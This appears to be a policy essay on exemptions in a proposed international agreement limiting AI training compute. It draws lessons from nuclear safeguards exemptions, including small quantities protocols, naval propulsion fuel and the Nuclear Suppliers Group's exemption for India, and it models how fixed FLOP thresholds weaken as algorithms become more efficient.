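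Such a device can leak very little if its only output is a yes-or-no answer. One answer an hour is 8,760 bits a year, about 1,100 characters of text, whereas the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model take more than a trillion bits. Trust is the harder problem, because the host worries that the device contains a hidden transmitter and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to answer yes. Both sides would have to help build it and choose at random which copy to install and which to take apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a capable state, so the device could not rely only on what the chips reported.

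A yes-or-no check would miss work on chips it was not connected to, and any danger its designers had not anticipated. It would also give inspectors little to act on when a site fails, because the host could blame a malfunction and the inspectors would have no evidence to show anyone else. The agreement would have to specify in advance what happens next, for example by requiring the host to switch off the chips until inspectors have visited.

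**A cap on uninspected chips.** The parties could let each army keep a small number of chips that nobody inspects. It would be the easiest option for a defence ministry to accept, and it would cover the chips in ships and aircraft that no inspector could follow. How much it would cost the agreement depends on the size of the cap. At 40 per cent of full speed, the uninspected chips would reach the Strict Threshold in the following times:

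| Uninspected H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 80 | About a year |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days |

Eighty chips might be enough for equipment on a few ships, but not for an intelligence agency that wants to search millions of documents. A cap of 10,000 chips would satisfy many more military users but make the Strict Threshold almost meaningless for the army that held them. The parties could make a larger cap safer by requiring the chips to be kept in small, widely separated groups, but they could not check this without some inspection.

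An army could also secretly hold more chips than the cap allowed. Inspectors could not count the uninspected chips, so they would have to estimate their number by subtracting the chips at monitored sites from the recorded total that the country had made or bought. For a country with a million H100s, an error of 1 per cent in that total could hide 10,000 chips.

For most military computing, a separate building with meters outside and a sealed device inside seems the most promising combination, because a cheater would have to defeat all three. A cap of a few dozen chips could cover computing that must travel with the forces. The main gap would be an undeclared cluster elsewhere on a base, which only a right to enter at short notice could close. The United States and China would each have to give up the veto over inspections of their own sites. Both accepted this in principle when they joined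 the Chemical Weapons Convention, but neither has faced a challenge inspection, and American law lets the president refuse one.

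## Whether exemptions weaken an agreement over time

If one army may keep 80 uninspected chips, other armies will ask for the same, and within a few years one of them may ask for 800. Nuclear agreements offer the best evidence on whether exemptions grow like this, because some of their exemptions are more than fifty years old. A few have stayed as small as their drafters intended, while others have attracted new applicants or remained in force after the thinking behind them changed.

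### Small quantities of nuclear material

Countries without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements based on a common model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. If a government asks, paragraph 36 requires the IAEA to exempt from safeguards gram quantities of nuclear material in measuring instruments, recoverable material in products such as alloys and ceramics, and plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, which gives off too much heat to be practical in a bomb.

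Paragraph 37 exempts other material by quantity. A country may have up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium exempted, for example, or 20 tonnes of thorium. For plutonium and enriched uranium together, the limit is one kilogram, but a kilogram of uranium doesn't always count as a kilogram. Enrichment is the share of the uranium that consists of the isotopes useful in bombs and most reactors, mainly uranium-235. The counted weight depends on it as follows:

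- Plutonium counts at its full weight.
- Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as weight × enrichment.
- Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent counts as weight × 5 × enrichment².

Fuel for power stations is often enriched to about 4 per cent. Each kilogram of it counts as 5 × 0.04², or 0.008 kilograms, so the one-kilogram allowance covers 1 ÷ 0.008 = 125 kilograms. At 20 per cent, the allowance is 5 kilograms under both uranium formulas, and at 90 per cent, which is weapons grade, it is 1.1 kilograms. Squaring the enrichment makes the allowance shrink quickly as the material becomes more useful in a bomb.

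The limits apply to each country's total. If each laboratory had its own one-kilogram allowance, ten laboratories could together hold ten kilograms of plutonium outside safeguards, more than the eight kilograms the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first weapon. The national limit keeps the whole country to one kilogram, an eighth of the IAEA's figure. The IAEA's governing board can raise the limits, but only for all countries alike, so no government can bargain for a larger allowance of its own.

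Paragraph 38 calls for safeguards to apply again to exempt material if an operator wants to process or store it together with safeguarded material. Otherwise an operator who had lost some safeguarded uranium could claim that the missing part was exempt. The accounts record each exemption and "de-exemption" as an inventory change, much as they record imports and exports.

A government could still misuse exempt material in experiments, but since 1972 it could not lawfully build up enough for a weapon, however many exemptions it requested.

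### Small quantities protocols

Governments later used the same limits to justify a much broader exemption. In 1974 the IAEA introduced a standard small quantities protocol (SQP) to spare countries with little or no nuclear material paperwork and inspections they had little need for. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024) explains that, to qualify, a country had to stay below the limits in paragraph 37 and keep no nuclear material in a reactor or similar facility.

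The 1974 text of the small quantities protocol suspended all inspections and most reporting, including a country's initial report of its nuclear material. The exemption depended on the country having little material, but the IAEA could not check whether this was true. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022), in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, say that the IAEA in effect agreed to a protocol whenever it had no information suggesting that the country did not qualify.

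The IAEA's board revised the standard text in 2005. The new version suspends fewer provisions and strengthens declarations and inspections, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Countries must now submit the initial report, and a country that decides to build a nuclear facility no longer qualifies.

The revision did not change existing protocols, however, because each was an agreement with one government, which had to consent to the new terms. By September 2021, amended protocols were in force for 69 countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. Two years later they were in force for 78. For 2024, the IAEA still counted 15 countries with the original text and could draw no conclusion about whether their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. El Balad's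 *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, citing the agency's annual statement, reports that the number of countries with the original text fell to 11 for 2025.

Most of the countries that kept the old text were small and had no nuclear industry, so their delay was probably harmless. Saudi Arabia is the important exception, because it planned to build nuclear power stations while still covered by a protocol meant for countries with almost nothing to inspect. In September 2023 its energy minister announced that the country had decided to give up the protocol, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024 (2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024).

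A compute agreement could easily repeat this mistake by excusing countries with few AI chips from reporting them. It should at least require these countries to make a first declaration and allow someone to check it. It should also apply any later rule changes to existing exemptions. Otherwise, each government would have to agree to the changes separately, which could take twenty years.

### Fuel for nuclear submarines

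The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make nuclear explosives, but it doesn't forbid some other military uses of nuclear energy, such as submarine reactors. According to Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, the interventions over limiting safeguards to peaceful activities in the treaty negotiations of 1967 and 1968 came mainly from Italy and Germany, which later helped get a matching clause into INFCIRC/153. Rauf criticizes the clause as a loophole.

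Paragraph 14 sets out how a government can use the exemption. The government tells the IAEA about the activity and confirms that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and that the material won't go into weapons while it is outside safeguards. The two sides then make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. Meanwhile, the government must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of all material outside safeguards under this exemption.

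The IAEA negotiates only timing, procedures and reporting. It has no power to approve or reject the military activity and may not learn secrets about it, so the government alone decides the purpose. An AI agreement with the same clause would let an army declare how many chips it had withdrawn from inspection without saying what they were being used for.

Paragraph 14 also sets no limit on the amount of material it can cover. The reactor of an American or British submarine is thought to contain hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, whereas the ordinary quantity exemption would cover about one kilogram. Rauf argues that inspectors would lose track of the material while it was at sea, so a government could divert it, and that every country that used the clause would set a precedent for the next.

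For almost fifty years this danger was theoretical. Canada planned to buy nuclear submarines in the late 1980s but gave up the idea. Then in 2021 Australia announced that it would acquire them under AUKUS, its pact with Britain and the United States. Brazil has been developing a nuclear submarine of its own for decades, and it too opened talks with the IAEA. South Korea followed in 2026:

| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
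|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reactor | Britain and the United States | Built in Brazil | Built in South Korea |
| Fuel | Highly enriched uranium, supplied inside the reactor | Low-enriched uranium from Brazil's own industry | Imported low-enriched uranium, made into fuel in South Korea |
| Position in late 2026 | In talks | In talks | First technical consultation held on 8 October |

Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* says that no country has yet concluded an arrangement under the clause. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reports that South Korea gave formal notice in September that it wanted to begin consultations, and that it hopes to launch its first submarine in the mid-2030s. It plans to use uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, which would need further enrichment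 to be suitable for a practical weapon. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the United States would not supply the uranium if the talks with the IAEA went badly, which gives South Korea a strong reason to accept good terms.

### The argument over who may approve the arrangements

China has objected to AUKUS at the IAEA for years. In November 2022 the AUKUS partners (2022) complained that some countries wanted the agency to suspend its talks with Australia until governments had set up a separate process to discuss the whole project. At the board meeting of 18 November 2026, the Chinese ambassador, Li Song, extended the objection to South Korea's project. He called it the second transfer of nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes, after AUKUS, and said the board and all member states should decide how to monitor the fuel, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to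 negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. By then the board's agenda had separate items on naval propulsion in Australia, Brazil and South Korea, and another on AUKUS transfers, as ПРАЙМ's *Сессия Совета управляющих МАГАТЭ начнется в Вене в среду* (2026) reports.

The AUKUS governments reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that every country has the right to discuss safeguards with the IAEA in confidence. Their September 2026 statement, reproduced in FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), calls China's agenda item politically motivated. The United States likewise told VOA that the IAEA already has authority to negotiate with South Korea.

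China has nuclear submarines and would prefer that its neighbours did not, so it is not a neutral critic, but it has found a real gap in the text. Paragraph 14 requires a government to make its arrangement "in agreement with the Agency", without specifying whether that means the staff or the board. The AUKUS governments promise that Australia's arrangement will go to the board "for appropriate action", and the European Union expects the same for South Korea's. That phrase leaves open whether the board could reject an arrangement or would only take note of it. Governments could have settled the question calmly in 1972, when no country's submarine plans depended on the answer.

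It is less clear that Australia's example caused South Korea's request. South Korean governments wanted nuclear submarines before AUKUS existed, mainly because of North Korea, and the decisive change was President Trump's approval in November 2025. Still, the United States probably found it harder to refuse South Korea after agreeing to help Australia. In about five years, three governments have asked to use the exemption, after a half-century in which none completed an arrangement under it. No fuel has yet left safeguards under the exemption, so it is unknown whether it lets anyone divert uranium.

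### The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India

India's nuclear test of 1974 led the main exporting countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have followed the rule in paragraph 4 of its guidelines (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008). Under this rule, they should supply listed nuclear goods to a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status only if it accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, present and future. India had weapons but no such status, and only a few of its reactors were under safeguards, so the rule barred nearly all sales to it.

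The rule already had two exceptions, which the IAEA published with the guidelines. In exceptional cases, members could make transfers essential to the safe operation of an existing plant. They could also carry out contracts signed before 3 April 1992 or, if they joined later, before they joined. Russia relied on the safety exception when it sold India fuel for the Tarapur power station in 2001, although most other members thought the sale broke the guidelines. Russia used the exception for old contracts to build two reactors at Kudankulam under a 1988 agreement.

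In September 2008, after pressure from the United States, the group agreed by consensus to exempt India from the requirement for full safeguards. In return India had promised:

- to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under permanent safeguards
- to sign an additional protocol with the IAEA
- to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing
- to control its nuclear exports according to the group's guidelines
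- not to spread enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it
- to support negotiations on a treaty to end production of material for weapons

India's plan opened 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, to inspection by 2014. Six of the 14 already had safeguards or were due to get them under earlier deals, so the exemption brought eight more under inspection. The remaining eight reactors stayed outside inspection, as did India's fast breeder programme, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. India also kept the right to decide whether any future reactor it built was civilian.

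Some of the promises were narrower than they sounded. The draft additional protocol described by the IAEA (2014) requires India to report exports of the equipment and materials on the model protocol's list, but India did not accept the model's wider inspections for undeclared work. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and several other members had wanted the exemption to end automatically if India tested another weapon, but the final decision only allowed any member to call for consultations.

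Supporters of the exemption, including Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, argued that India would never give up its weapons to join the treaty, so inspecting some of its reactors was better than insisting on all and getting almost none. Inspectors gained access to the eight additional reactors. According to El Balad, the IAEA concluded that the safeguarded material and facilities in India stayed in peaceful use in 2025.

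Critics objected that India got most of the treaty's commercial benefits without its main obligation. India was short of uranium, and every tonne it imported for its civilian reactors could free a tonne of its own for uninspected plants. Pakistan asked for similar treatment but did not get it, and it cited India's exemption when it blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of material for weapons.

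India has not tested a weapon since the exemption, but it had not tested one in the previous ten years either. Outside estimates of its arsenal rose from perhaps 60 or 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025. Pakistan's arsenal grew from about 60 to 170 over the same period without an exemption, so rivalry between the two countries probably explains more of the growth than imported uranium does.

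India's exemption had mixed effects as a precedent. No other country has received one in the 18 years since. But China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan soon afterwards, claiming they belonged to a deal it had made before it joined the group in 2004. American officials disputed this, though they were in a weak position to insist on the rule after arranging India's exemption. China's legal argument relied on the old exception for existing contracts and did not depend on India's exemption.

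In 2011 the group also narrowed what India could buy by amending paragraphs 6 and 7 of its guidelines, which cover sensitive exports. The amended text was later circulated with a letter to the IAEA (2012). Members may now supply enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries that meet several criteria, including membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has never joined. Governments can therefore tighten an exemption after granting it, as they did when they dropped the exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. In India's case the change was easier because it did not take away reactors or fuel that India had already bought.

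### Why a fixed compute allowance grows

A kilogram of plutonium can do roughly what it could in 1972, so a limit in kilograms has kept its meaning. A limit in FLOP doesn't, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If methods become g times as efficient each year, then after t years a run of C FLOP does the work that once took C × g^t. The following table applies this to MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP:

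| Yearly gain in efficiency | Old-method equivalent after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.8 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10^24 | 36 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^27 |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an exemption for a hospital's run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would, after two years, permit what used to take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, even if its wording stayed the same.

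Scher and colleagues use the three-fold rate, which comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. That study compared more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given score at predicting text halved about every eight months. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Six-fold progress is slightly above that range. Later work by the research group Epoch AI, which compared models on many tests, suggested gains faster than three-fold, but with wide uncertainty. The six-fold row is best read as a warning of what could happen during a period of fast progress.

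All of these figures can vary. Progress comes partly in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of progress at the three-fold rate. A method that saves a lot of compute on a large run may save little on a small one. Better text prediction also may not bring equal gains in skill at designing drugs or breaking into computers. For these reasons, the five-year column is much less reliable than the one-year column.

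MIRI's exemption for undeclared clusters of up to 16 H100s weakens in the same way. To keep the same assurance about what such a cluster could train, the parties would have to lower the limit to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and think that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

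*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends raising thresholds over time, which would widen the exemption. If a government raised its threshold tenfold in two years while methods became nine times as efficient, developers just below it could train with the equivalent of 90 times as much compute as before. Raising the threshold makes sense if the danger always lies with the newest and largest models, but little sense if some fixed level of capability is dangerous, because exempt developers would eventually be able to reach that level. The paper acknowledges that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for regulating compute.

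### MIRI's answer: restrict the research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes training more efficient, so that the limit stays meaningful. They acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but think it necessary here because steady progress would erode the thresholds, a sudden jump could overtake them with little warning, and a very different approach to AI might need far less compute. They hope to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and believe this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

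The restrictions could help without being perfect, but they would have to work very well for a long time, because the halt that Scher and colleagues contemplate could last for decades. If hidden or accidental progress still made training 10 per cent more efficient each year, 10^24 FLOP after a decade would be equivalent to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, which an approval body could probably tolerate. If progress continued at 50 per cent a year, it would be equivalent to 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

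Exemptions would add to the pressure on the restrictions. A carmaker allowed one expensive training run a year would have a reason to look for cheaper methods. If the CTB whitelisted such a method for the carmaker, other developers could presumably use it too, unless the CTB tied each whitelist entry to a particular use. Large exempt runs would also give steady work to the people most able to improve training. The chemical industry poses a milder version of this problem, because making more fertiliser doesn't teach engineers to get twice as much nerve agent from the same ingredients.

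### Ceilings, expiry dates, reviews and publication

**National ceilings** kept the IAEA's quantity exemptions small, but they would need a different design for compute. A country could combine ten separate kilograms of plutonium into one bomb. It couldn't combine ten finished driving models into a superintelligence, but it could pool the chips used to train them. If ten carmakers each had 2,000 H100s, a government that seized and connected all 20,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months with the chips running at half their peak speed. One carmaker's chips would need more than three years. An agreement should therefore limit the total number of chips assigned to exempt training in each country as well as the size of each run.

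The ceiling should include clusters too small to declare, since a thousand of them could hold 16,000 H100s. The parties could also weight computing by its use, as the IAEA weights material by how close it is to a weapon. They might count a FLOP used for a general-purpose language model in full and one used for medical scans at a tenth. Physicists could derive the weights for uranium from the work needed to enrich it further, but nobody has a comparable basis for AI, and every industry would lobby for a low weight.

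**Expiry dates** would stop a permission from becoming more generous indefinitely as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a fixed allowance provides twice as much effective compute in less than eight months, or in less than five if efficiency grows six-fold. A two-year permission for repeated runs could become nine times as generous at the slower rate, or 36 times at the faster one, before anyone had to review it. Annual expiry would be safer, but a carmaker planning a factory around its software might find one year unworkable. A compromise would be to grant the permission for several years but reduce the permitted FLOP on a schedule fixed in advance. Expiry would not affect models that developers have already trained.

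Renewal could also become automatic. To prevent this, a permission should lapse unless the approval body renews it. The 1974 protocols had the opposite default, since they continued until the country agreed to change them.

**Automatic review** would replace a guess about future progress with a measurement. The approval body could keep a fixed set of tests and record the least compute anyone had used to reach each score. When that amount fell by half, every allowance would also fall by half unless the members voted to keep the allowances unchanged. By contrast, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, as circulated by the IAEA, say only that members will reconsider their safeguards requirements "whenever appropriate", so any member content with the current rules can easily argue that the time is not right.

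Efficiency would have to be measured separately for each kind of model. If language models became twice as efficient and driving models did not, a common rule would reduce a carmaker's allowance because of progress it could not use. Developers would also have a reason to hide their most efficient methods, since revealing one would shrink their allowance. Inspectors with access to the code of exempt runs could find some of these methods, but they would miss any used elsewhere.

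Publication would let other governments notice that exemptions were multiplying before the practice became settled. Nuclear safeguards allow little publication. INFCIRC/153 forbids the IAEA to publish what it learns in applying an agreement, except for summaries that its board approves and the countries concerned accept. The Joint Commission's exemptions for Iran became controversial in 2016 partly because it had kept them secret. The naval cases have been more open, with annual reports on Australia since 2022 and on Brazil since 2023, according to Head Topics' *IAEA, 한국 핵추진잠수함 사업에 '만족' 표하며 첫 보고서 공개*. South Korea's foreign ministry released the first report on its programme in November.

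Every published exemption also gives the next applicant a precedent to cite. This is a reason to publish the grounds and conditions with it, so that a company that wants to train a chatbot can't simply point to the hospitals' 3 × 10^24 FLOP and demand the same. Armies would not accept so much detail, but they could report the total number of chips they had withdrawn from inspection, much as paragraph 14 requires governments to report the total quantity of their submarine fuel. The totals would at least show whether the number had grown, for example from 80 to 800.
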